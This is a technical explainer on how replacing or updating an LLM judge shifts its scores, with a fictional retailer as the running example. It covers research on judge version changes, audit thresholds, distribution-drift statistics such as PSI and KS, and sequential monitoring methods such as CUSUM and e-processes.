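An average shift is only one way in which a new judge can differ from an old one. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score for an item x as

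s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of the item on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w contains the weight of each criterion. The product w·z(x) is the weighted sum of the assessments. The offset b shifts every sum by the same amount, and the increasing function g turns the result into a score.

In the retailer's case, the criteria might be accuracy and completeness, each rated from 0 to 10. Suppose the old judge weights them equally, with b = 0 and no further transformation. The table shows three changes to this judge. In the first, b falls by 1; in the second, the weights become 0.25 for accuracy and 0.75 for completeness; and in the third, g becomes flat.

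| Answer (accuracy, completeness) | Old score | Origin change | Order change | Resolution failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 4) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| B (6, 6) | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C (4, 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.25 | 6 |

After a change of *origin*, the answers stay in the same order, and subtracting 1 from each old score gives the new one. After a change of *order*, C moves from last place to first. A and B, which had the same score, now have different ones, so no formula can convert old scores to new ones. After a failure of *resolution*, the scores no longer distinguish the answers at all.

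A formula for converting scores exists when the new weights are a positive multiple of the old ones, w_new = c·w_old. It is

s_new = g_new(c·(g_old⁻¹(s_old) − b_old) + b_new)

Inverting the old g and subtracting the old offset recovers the old weighted sum. Multiplying that sum by c, adding the new offset and applying the new g gives the new score. Zhang and Yang prove that if the weights are not proportional and the items vary enough, the two versions must rank some pairs of items in opposite orders.

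They applied the model to three pairs of open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download and keep fixed. The judges scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' ratings were available. Of the 348 proposals, 48 served as anchors, some with known flaws and some without, and the other 300 formed the pool. The table shows results from 220 pool proposals for Qwen and Gemma and from all 300 for Mistral. Kendall's tau is 1 if both versions of a judge put every pair of proposals in the same order.

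| Replacement | Average shift (standard deviations) | Kendall's tau | Share of the top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Some of this reshuffling is noise, because some of the top 30% also changes when the same judge scores the same proposals twice. Zhang and Yang measured that noise by running each version twice. For Qwen, replacing the judge changed about 12 percentage points more of the top group than rerunning it did. The difference was about 35 points for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

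They classify Qwen as mainly a change of origin and Gemma as a change of order. Gemma's small average shift hid large movements in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This may well have been an improvement, since Gemma 4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

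A newer judge might also score differently because it has more knowledge of the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a narrowing of 0.143 or more. Irrelevant background facts in the same format narrowed it at least as much, so the format probably mattered more than the content. But a language model had extracted the relevant facts, which covered only about 5% of the risks reviewers had identified, so evidence chosen by experts might narrow the gap more.

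### How Mistral-Small 3.2 stopped discriminating

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool proposals the same score. It had become more lenient on average, but the average was no longer a useful summary because the scores barely distinguished good proposals from bad ones. On the anchors, the score gap between sound and flawed proposals fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations.

The rest of the output looked normal. All 252 responses that Zhang and Yang checked contained a readable score, and the explanations were of ordinary length and specific to each proposal. The new model could also still find problems. When they asked it to list defects without giving a score, it found an average of 8.75 in the flawed anchors and 8.0 in the sound ones. That difference is small, but the older version had listed more defects in the sound proposals than in the flawed ones. The new model failed when it turned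 its assessment into a score, so someone who checked the judge by reading its explanations could easily have missed the problem.

Changing the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did not help. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, reducing the share of anchors with the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. On a set of 48 code-review items, the new model was much more lenient than the old one but distinguished correct from faulty code almost as well. The collapse therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and task.

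### Auditing a new judge before switching

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on anchors from the same domain before relying on it, which takes about 200 calls. For the retailer, the anchors would be answers known to be good, answers with known errors and a sample of ordinary answers. The team would run both versions of the judge on all of these more than once and ask three questions in order.

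| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has resolution collapsed? | More than half the scores are identical, or good and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not deploy |
| Has the order changed? | Old and new versions agree on order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Rescore the items or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin moved? | More than 10% of verdicts change at the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

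The sequence matters because calibration, a repair that a later section covers, can't restore information that the scores have lost. The exact thresholds are less certain because Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing data from the three open-weight pairs. When they resampled the anchors, the 0.30 rule flagged the collapsed Mistral judge only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign of the collapse.

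Zhang and Yang then tried the thresholds on two new pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and 12.5% of verdicts changed, so the audit recommended calibration. On 220 other proposals, the shift was 0.73 and 33% of verdicts changed, so the audit had detected a real problem but underestimated its size. Replacing DeepSeek's smaller "flash" model with its "pro" model made scores 0.42 standard deviations more lenient, and the audit again recommended calibration. They did not check that result on a larger pool.

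These trials tested the resolution and origin thresholds but did not test for changes in order. The GPT pair would probably have failed such a test, since Kendall's tau was 0.85 between the versions, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for repeated runs of each. Qwen, supposedly a change of origin, would have failed too. It is therefore better to treat the three failures as problems that can occur together than as alternative diagnoses.

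The choice of anchors matters as much as the number. About 24 were enough for judges that still worked, provided they included both good and flawed items. When Zhang and Yang picked eight at random, 62% of the draws lacked one of the two kinds, which made the separation check impossible. Each surface also needs its own audit. A judge that passes on refund emails may fail on technical questions in the chat window, as Mistral's different results on proposals and code suggest.

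### Are newer judges stricter, or better?

Sunkavalli and, separately, Zhang and Yang compared a total of nine pairs of older and newer judges. This count excludes DeepSeek, where the models differed in size. The newer judge was stricter in four pairs and more lenient in four, and the direction for Gemma was unclear. The direction can reverse even within one family, as Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. These results show that newer judges are not always stricter, but nine pairs are too few to estimate how often they are. Six of the nine pairs also ran on hosted endpoints, where differences in how the models were served may have contributed to the shift.

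The evidence that newer judges are better is also mixed. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of upgrading a judge, moving to a larger Qwen3 model or to a later release of MiniMax. After correction for multiple testing, only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models differed significantly. Both were between the 1.7-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, so they reflect an increase in size rather than a newer release. On one dataset, the larger model raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. None of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases was significant, and pairwise accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

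Better judges were still biased by the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the latest MiniMax release in 14.7%.

Three of their four datasets asked which of two answers was better, so most of their results could not reveal a change in severity. Accuracy can also stay similar while many verdicts change, because new errors may cancel out new successes. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) counted the new errors in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades. They used two fixed prompts, a simple one called UMBRELA and a rubric-based one called EXAM.

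Newer versions showed no consistent improvement. On the 2019 test collection, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered the rate of matching the human grade from 56% to 36% with the UMBRELA prompt. With EXAM, the same replacement raised the rate from 39% to 45%. So a company can't assume that an update that suits one prompt will suit another.

Yu and colleagues call a judgement a *regression* if the older version got it right and the newer one gets it wrong. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 with UMBRELA made judgements clearly better overall, with 21.8% of cases going from wrong to right, but it also produced regressions in 6.7% of cases.

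Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini with the same prompt produced a regression rate of 28.0%. This must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct ones. Losing 28% of the correct judgements could not have lowered exact matches by 20 points or more on both collections. The new model therefore got wrong nearly half of the judgements that the old one had got right.

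Small regression rates are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a regression rate of 2.3% compared with version 3.7. The researchers ran each Gemini model three times, and its overall accuracy barely varied. But they did not report how many individual grades changed between runs, so some of the 2.3% may be noise.

They also looked for the causes of regressions in the Gemini Flash family. With EXAM, they attributed 33.3% to an overly strict threshold for relevance and another 14.2% to giving too much credit to passages that mentioned the topic only in passing. Because all of these cases were errors, the first figure doesn't establish that newer judges are harsher overall. In 18.3% of cases, the model's reasoning was sound but its score contradicted it, which resembles the Mistral failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under study, sorted the cases by cause, and the researchers checked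 only 50 by hand.

All four studies are recent preprints, and they use different tasks and measures, but they all found that a judge's age and general ability are poor predictors of how it will score a particular product's output.

### Pinning a version and scoring in parallel

A company can avoid some unexpected changes by *pinning* the judge, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of whatever the vendor serves under a general name. Pinning is most reliable when the company runs open weights on its own computers, because it can use a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that the weights are the same. The company also has to keep the prompt, decoding settings, parser and serving software fixed. With a hosted model, it can record these details where they are available, but it depends on the vendor to keep the rest unchanged.

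Access to a pinned model can also end without much warning. During Sunkavalli's study, the hosting platform classified Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model and cut off access between the Portuguese and English parts. The model had already finished scoring the Portuguese essays, so the study could still compare judge versions on those, but it has no usable English results for the comparison. A company that waits until the old judge is unavailable may be unable to compare it with the new one, unless it has kept the old scores and the items they belong to.

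When both versions of the judge are available, the retailer can run them on the same live answers for a few weeks before switching. Any difference in pass rate then comes from the judge, because the customers, questions and answers are the same. Running the old judge twice on some of the answers would show how many verdicts change through noise alone.

Suppose the old judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers and the new one passes 725. The net change is 75, but more verdicts than that may have changed. For example, 115 answers might go from pass to fail and 40 from fail to pass. To find out which judge is more accurate, people need to label only the 155 answers on which the judges disagree, since the judges are either both right or both wrong about each of the others. If the old judge is right on 100 of the 155 and the new one on 55, the new judge makes 45 more errors on the 1,000 answers.

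During the overlap, the dashboard should show the two pass rates as separate lines, because joining the old line to the new one would make the switch look like a sudden fall in the assistant's quality. Parallel scoring works only when the retailer knows about the replacement. To catch a silent update, the retailer has to keep rescoring an anchor set, which a later section explains.

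## What can a comparison of two score distributions show?

Parallel scoring compares two judges on the same answers, but in an ordinary week the retailer has one judge and two batches of answers, such as last month's and this month's. Without reference labels, the retailer can compare only how often the judge gave each score in each batch.

### Three ways to measure the gap

Suppose the scores fall into four bins, and the two lowest bins have grown.

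| Bin | Last month | This month | PSI term | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0 |

The *population stability index* (PSI) works bin by bin. If r is a bin's share in the reference period and c is its share in the current one,

PSI = Σ (c − r)·ln(c/r)

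A term is positive whether its bin grows or shrinks, so changes can't cancel out. Here the terms add up to about 0.18.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* (KS) is the largest gap between two distributions in the share of answers at or below any given score. Here the gap is largest at the second-lowest bin. The bottom two bins held 30% of answers last month and hold 50% now, so KS is 0.20. *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the bins are one point apart, it equals the sum of the gaps at each score, here 0.40 points. The average score fell by the same amount, from 2.9 to 2.5, because no answers had to move up.

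Unlike PSI and KS, Wasserstein distance depends on how far the scores move. Suppose four bins each hold 25% of the answers, and 10% of all answers then move out of the top bin. If they land one bin lower, PSI is 0.08, KS is 0.10 and Wasserstein distance is 0.10. If they land in the bottom bin, PSI and KS stay the same, but Wasserstein distance rises to 0.30.

All three measures are harder to apply to judge scores because the scores are coarse and often tied. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers from 0 to 100. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and between 75% and almost 100% of the scores were multiples of five. The spread of scores was equivalent to using 7 to 12 levels equally often. Scores can also cluster at the top of the scale. The judge in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gave full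 marks in 78.9% of its ratings on a five-point scale, which leaves little room for scores to rise if the answers improve.

Analysts often calculate PSI with ten bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. That is impossible when 79% of the answers share one score. For a judge's scores, it is better to give each regularly used score its own bin and use PSI or the closely related chi-squared test. Wasserstein distance also works with tied scores, but it counts a step from 1 to 2 the same as a step from 4 to 5.

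KS is easy to calculate on tied scores but harder to interpret, because the usual significance tables assume continuous scores. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) explains that with discrete scores, the critical values depend on the reference distribution. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the answers between the two months many times and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. With pass/fail verdicts, KS and Wasserstein distance both equal the size of the change in the pass rate.

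PSI also becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one period. Analysts often merge the empty bin with its neighbour, which can hide that a judge has started using a score it never used before. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for data with small categories. This measure stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two.

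### The customary cut-offs

PSI comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether today's borrowers still resemble the ones whose data they used to build a credit-scoring model. Potgieter and colleagues trace the name and the usual cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 should be investigated, and a higher value may mean the model needs to be rebuilt.

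Nobody derived these numbers from a tolerable amount of harm or a false-alarm rate. They also vary between sources. Minitab's software manual, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, already calls a PSI of 0.2 severe.

The cut-offs are far too lax for a pass rate. In the earlier example, the share of good answers from the retailer's assistant fell from 80% to 70%, and the pass rate fell from 0.80 to 0.725. PSI for that change is 0.03, well inside the "no action" band. It would not reach 0.10 until the pass rate had fallen to about 0.66, when only 61% of the answers would be good.

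A borrowed cut-off can even be impossible to reach. The software for coordinating AI agents described in *Qualixar OS* (2026) suspends a judge when the Jensen–Shannon divergence of its scores from a reference distribution exceeds 0.877. With natural logarithms, this divergence can't exceed 0.69, so the alarm would never go off. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1, and the alarm would go off only if the two distributions barely overlapped. The four-bin example above has a divergence of 0.02 with natural logarithms and 0.03 with base-2 logarithms.

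### Sample size

Two random samples of answers differ a little even if nothing has changed. Let n and m be the sizes of the two samples and k the number of bins. Ba sets out the known result that, when there has been no change and the samples are large, the quantity

PSI·nm/(n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The result gives the PSI that chance alone exceeds in 5% of comparisons.

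| Answers in each sample | Four bins | Ten bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0034 |

A PSI of 0.18 from four bins is only just statistically significant with 100 answers a month, but overwhelmingly so with 1,000. With ten bins and 100 answers a month, chance alone produces an average PSI of 0.18. If nothing has changed, PSI shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, although Minitab's manual states that it tends to increase with sample size.

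A fixed cut-off can cause many false alarms when batches are small. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing daily batches from an unchanging set of census records, with an alarm at a PSI of 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 with batches of 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200. The records had 14 features, so a single column of scores would probably set off fewer false alarms.

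Large samples have the opposite problem, because trivial changes become statistically significant. Suppose the pass rate falls from 80.0% to 79.6%, with 100,000 answers in each month. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.05 to 0.75 percentage points, so the fall is probably real, but it may be too small to be worth investigating.

Potgieter and colleagues recommend testing whether the change exceeds a tolerance set in advance, rather than whether any change occurred. Their statistic, the sum of (c − r)²/r over the bins, has critical values that depend on the sample size, the number of bins and the largest shift in any bin that the user will accept. If the retailer tolerates two points, the fall of 0.4 points raises no alarm. The retailer still has to choose the tolerance, and the scores don't show how much harm a two-point change does.

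A significance test can miss a real change in scores. With 1,000 answers in each period, chance alone can easily move a pass rate of 0.80 by 3.5 percentage points, so a dashboard that shows no significant change is compatible with a real fall of three points. Ba advises against drawing any conclusion from a null result unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest change that matters.

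These calculations treat the answers as independent. If one late delivery van causes 300 nearly identical complaints, the retailer has much less information than 300 independent answers would provide.

### Choosing a baseline

The reference period has its own sampling error, which more current data can't remove. If the baseline has only 100 answers in ten bins, chance pushes PSI above 0.17 in about 5% of comparisons, however many answers the current month has. Treating a small baseline as exact can also cause more false alarms. In Ba's simulations with five bins and equal samples, it raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

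A long baseline can be a poor choice if it mixes several versions of the assistant or the judge. The best baseline is usually a stable period from which people have labelled a sample of answers, so that the retailer knows how accurate the evaluator was at the time. Without those labels, the retailer may unknowingly compare new scores with scores from a period when the evaluator was inaccurate.

Some teams compare each week with the week before. Because this *rolling* baseline adapts to gradual change, it can miss that change. If the retailer scores 1,000 answers a week and the pass rate falls by one percentage point a week, from 0.80 to 0.65 over 15 weeks, hardly any of the weekly comparisons will look unusual. A fixed baseline would reveal the fall within a few weeks, so it makes sense to keep both.

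Regular cycles can look like drift. Suppose the pass rate is 0.82 on weekdays and 0.74 at weekends, when customers ask harder questions, and traffic is the same every day. The average is then 0.82 for Tuesday to Thursday and 0.77 for Friday to Sunday, so a three-day window shows a five-point fall every weekend. Windows of whole weeks remove this cycle. The natural comparison for January's rush of gift returns is the previous January, but the assistant, the judge and the returns policy may all have changed since then. Comparing the same kind of question in both periods helps, if each period has enough of them.

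### Small slices and many slices

A serious problem in a small slice of traffic can be hard to see in the overall pass rate. If Spanish answers make up 5% of the retailer's traffic and their pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while everything else stays the same, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.015.

| Answers compared | Number in each period | Pass rate before and after | PSI | PSI exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
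|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 to 0.785 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Spanish only | 50 | 0.80 to 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The change is easy to see in the 50 Spanish answers but gets lost in the full set of 1,000. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) similarly found that common drift detectors missed a change in a subgroup unless it covered a large part of the data. Opposite changes in different slices can also cancel out. The overall pass rate can even change when no slice's pass rate has, because a slice with a low pass rate now makes up a larger share of the answers.

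Checking each slice separately produces more false alarms. If the retailer tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the retailer flags a slice only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed.

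The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Ba recommends, is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0025, and flags that slice and every slice before it. If the smallest four p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03 and none of the others meets its limit, it flags three slices, where Bonferroni flags one. It permits some false alarms but keeps their expected share among the flagged slices to at most 5%. Ba states this guarantee for independent tests, but slices such as "Spanish" and "refunds" overlap, so their tests may not be independent. Repeating the tests every day adds more false alarms, which the next section covers.

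The retailer should choose its slices before looking at the results, starting with those where a failure would do the most harm. A slice with ten answers a month is too small for any of these tests, so reading all ten is better.

### Does a detected shift matter?

Much of the evidence on shift detectors comes from image classifiers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one digit. They tested whether different methods could distinguish the altered sets from the originals. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

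| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's probabilities for each class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The classifier's verdicts only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predictions of a new classifier trained to separate old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method applied a KS test to each class probability, with a Bonferroni correction. Reducing the same classifier's output to verdicts made detection much worse. A team that stores only "pass" and "fail" therefore probably discards useful information, although many hosted judges don't return probabilities. Even the best method had trouble detecting shifts that affected few images. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of shifts when a tenth of the images had changed and 84% when all the images had changed.

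Later results show that the ranking of methods depends on the data. Rabanser and colleagues had found that maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares many features at once, performed about as well as separate KS tests on each feature. Singh found that with default settings it almost never detected a shift in one column of the census data, while KS caught the largest shift on up to 90% of days. For text, *ASK-NN* (2026) compared numerical representations of human and GPT-4 writing, and most of the tests it tried could separate the two with moderately sized samples. A small fall in accuracy on refund questions would be harder to detect than this large difference in style.

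A clearly detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test images of the handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes sloped differently, but it did not harm the classifier. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested models on tabular data on subjects such as hospital readmissions and credit defaults. On four datasets, every standard detector easily distinguished the new data from the old, but accuracy had fallen by less than about 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm.

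Rabanser and colleagues proposed separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the examples that look least like the old data and checking the classifier on them. This check still requires labels, but the researchers needed only enough to cover 0.1% to 1% of the examples. It can't find problems among examples that resemble the old data.

### A fall in quality that leaves no trace

An evaluator's errors can exactly hide a change in quality. The table applies the pass-rate equation p = q·a + (1 − q)·b to two changes from the baseline.

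| Situation | q | a | b | Pass rate | Bad answers that pass, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Quality falls and more bad answers pass | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Quality is constant and fewer good answers pass | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 40 |

In the second row, customers receive more than three times as many bad answers that the evaluator has passed. The pass rate has not changed, so PSI, KS and Wasserstein distance are all zero, and more data would not change that. In the third row, all three measures are above zero although the assistant is as good as before. Li describes the usual way of reading a dashboard, which assumes that the judge stays the same and a falling score means a worse product. Someone reading the scores this way would miss the problem in the second row and, in the third, send engineers to repair an assistant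 that works.

A switch to a model that makes more mistakes, but more plausible ones, could produce the second row. An improvement could also produce the same pass rate, since q = 0.90, a = 0.85 and b = 0.35 again give 0.80.

The score distribution combines the scores of good answers and bad ones. If each group's scores are distributed as they were at the baseline, the overall shape shows how the proportions of good and bad answers have changed. But if bad answers start to score like good ones, the overall shape can stay the same while the share of bad answers grows, even when the recorded scores are detailed.

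### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods are meant to estimate a model's current accuracy from old labels and new, unlabelled data. The simplest uses the model's average confidence on the new data as the estimate, so an evaluator with an average confidence of 90% in its verdicts gets an estimated accuracy of 90%. This works only if the confidence is still calibrated on the new data.

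Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The retailer's evaluator was wrong on 8% of the old labelled answers, so the method finds the confidence level that 8% of those answers fall below. If 13% of this month's answers fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 87%. On image and language datasets, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

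The method depends on confidence falling when accuracy does. In LeVine and colleagues' study of translated summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the method would have overestimated accuracy. The retailer's heat-pump answers could cause the same problem if the evaluator passes fluent answers containing technical mistakes with high confidence.

*Importance weighting* instead assumes that only the mix of answers has changed, and that each kind of answer is as likely to be good as before. Suppose the evaluator is right on 92% of English answers and 77% of Spanish ones, and the Spanish share grows from 5% to 25%. Each old Spanish answer counts five times (0.25/0.05) and each old English one 0.79 times (0.75/0.95), which lowers the estimated accuracy from 91% to 88%. The method fails for answers about heat pumps because there are no old ones to reweight.

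Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, accuracy on new data can be worked out without labels only if the assumptions about the shift pin down how the correct label now depends on the input. The data do not show which assumption is right. Suppose the retailer's pass rate falls to 0.725:

| What the retailer assumes stayed the same | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
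| The evaluator's error rates on good and bad answers | 70% |
| The chance that a passed or failed answer is good | 74% |
| The quality of the answers (the evaluator got stricter) | 80% |

The first two estimates correspond to label shift and covariate shift. Nothing in the pass rate rules out any of the three rows.

All these methods fail when the correct verdict for a given answer changes but the answers do not. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank company shares, proves a version of this for fixed models that predict errors from the inputs. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, no summary of those models' predictions can detect the change better than chance. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that many methods advertised as detecting concept drift monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that the inputs and the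 correct outputs change together.

A more elaborate detector has the same weakness. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method from Amoukou and colleagues (2024) that trains a model to estimate errors and raises an alarm when the estimated errors increase. This method can distinguish some harmful shifts from harmless ones, but only if the errors the model was trained on still count as errors and any new kinds resemble them.

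None of these methods would detect the cut in the retailer's returns window. The share of correct verdicts fell from 92% to 82% under the new policy, but the answers, scores and confidence stayed the same, so the accuracy estimates would too.

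## How can scores be watched continuously without constant false alarms?

The significance tests described so far have a 5% false-alarm rate only if the retailer runs them once. A dashboard runs them every day, so false alarms accumulate over days as they do over slices. If nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Repeating a test as data accumulates raises the chance of a false alarm, though more slowly than repeating it on independent data, because the samples overlap. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm if it is repeated once after the sample has doubled. With ten evenly spaced looks the chance is about 19%, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*,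 simulated streams of yes/no outcomes and computed an ordinary lower confidence limit for the average. The limit was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended, when they checked it once. When they rechecked it as data came in, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%. Li found that a rolling z-test raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

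A Bonferroni correction can cover repeated looks, but the false-alarm probability allowed at each look has to shrink because the number of looks has no limit. One scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried gives the i-th look 6/(π²i²) of the total, so if the total is 5%, the tenth look gets 0.03%. This controls false alarms but makes the test insensitive, because it ignores the overlap between looks.

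### CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and adaptive windows

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small pieces of evidence instead of testing each batch separately. Suppose 20% of the retailer's answers normally fail and the retailer wants to catch a rise to 30%. A failed answer contributes ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, because failures are more likely at the higher rate, and a passed answer contributes ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. After each answer, the retailer updates the total:

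S_new = max(0, S_old + contribution)

The method raises an alarm when its running total, S, reaches a threshold h. Starting from zero, two failures and a pass give totals of 0.41, 0.81 and 0.68. The total can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't hide a later decline.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With these contributions, the average number of answers before a false alarm, called the *average run length*, is at least e^h. Once 30% of answers fail, the total rises by an average of 0.028 per answer, so detection takes roughly h/0.028 answers. The retailer scores 1,000 answers a week.

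| Average run length of at least | Threshold h | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers (a week) | 6.9 | 250 answers |
| 10,000 answers (ten weeks) | 9.2 | 330 answers |
| 52,000 answers (a year) | 10.9 | 390 answers |

Making false alarms 52 times rarer therefore adds only about 140 answers to the delay. But these figures apply only to the change the retailer had in mind. If the failure rate rises only to 25%, the average contribution is close to zero, and the alarm with the one-year threshold takes around 2,000 answers to sound. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) points out that a limit on the average run length, which is the guarantee used here, still allows a false alarm to occur eventually with probability one.

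The *Page–Hinkley test* is a variant for when the normal failure rate is unknown. It compares each answer with the average so far. If x is 1 for a failed answer and 0 for a passed one, each answer adds

x − (average so far) − d

to a total, where d is a small allowance for harmless variation. The alarm goes off when the total has risen by more than a set amount above its lowest point. The weakness is that the average also absorbs the change. Suppose the failure rate rises from 20% to 30% after 1,000 answers, with d = 0.05 and an alarm at 20. The total at first gains 0.05 per answer, but the gain shrinks as the average moves up. On average the total rises by only about 19 before it starts to fall again, so whether the alarm goes off is largely a matter of chance.

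*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, adjusts the amount of history it keeps. After each answer, it tries different ways of splitting the stored answers into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a cut-off, it discards the oldest answers. In the basic version, with n₀ older and n₁ newer answers and n in total, the cut-off is

√[½(1/n₀ + 1/n₁)·ln(4n/δ)]

With 1,000 answers in each part and δ = 0.05, the failure rates have to differ by 11 percentage points to trigger a cut. With only 200 answers in the newer part, they have to differ by 19 points. The value δ limits the chance of a false cut at each step, so false cuts can accumulate over a long run. A correct cut can also mislead, because the worse level becomes the new baseline and the dashboard looks stable again.

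### A running bet on disagreements

An e-process limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the scores. The easiest way to build one is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the scores have not drifted.

Suppose the retailer has people label a random sample of answers and records whether the evaluator's verdict disagrees with each label. How to choose the sample is a question for a later section. The null hypothesis is that the chance of disagreement is at most 10%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each label multiplies it by

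1 + λ(x − 0.10)

where x is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 2, a disagreement multiplies the money by 2.8 and an agreement multiplies it by 0.8. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. At lower rates the gambler expects a loss. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the rate is above 10%.

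*Ville's inequality* makes this precise. If the null hypothesis is true, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(the evidence ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. Stopping can't turn a fair or losing game into a profitable one, so the expected fortune is still at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would bring the expected fortune above 1.

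Six disagreements in 20 labels give 2.8⁶ × 0.8¹⁴ = 21.2, which is enough to trigger an alarm. Five disagreements in 20 give 6.1, which is not enough. Three disagreements in a row at the start also trigger an alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22.

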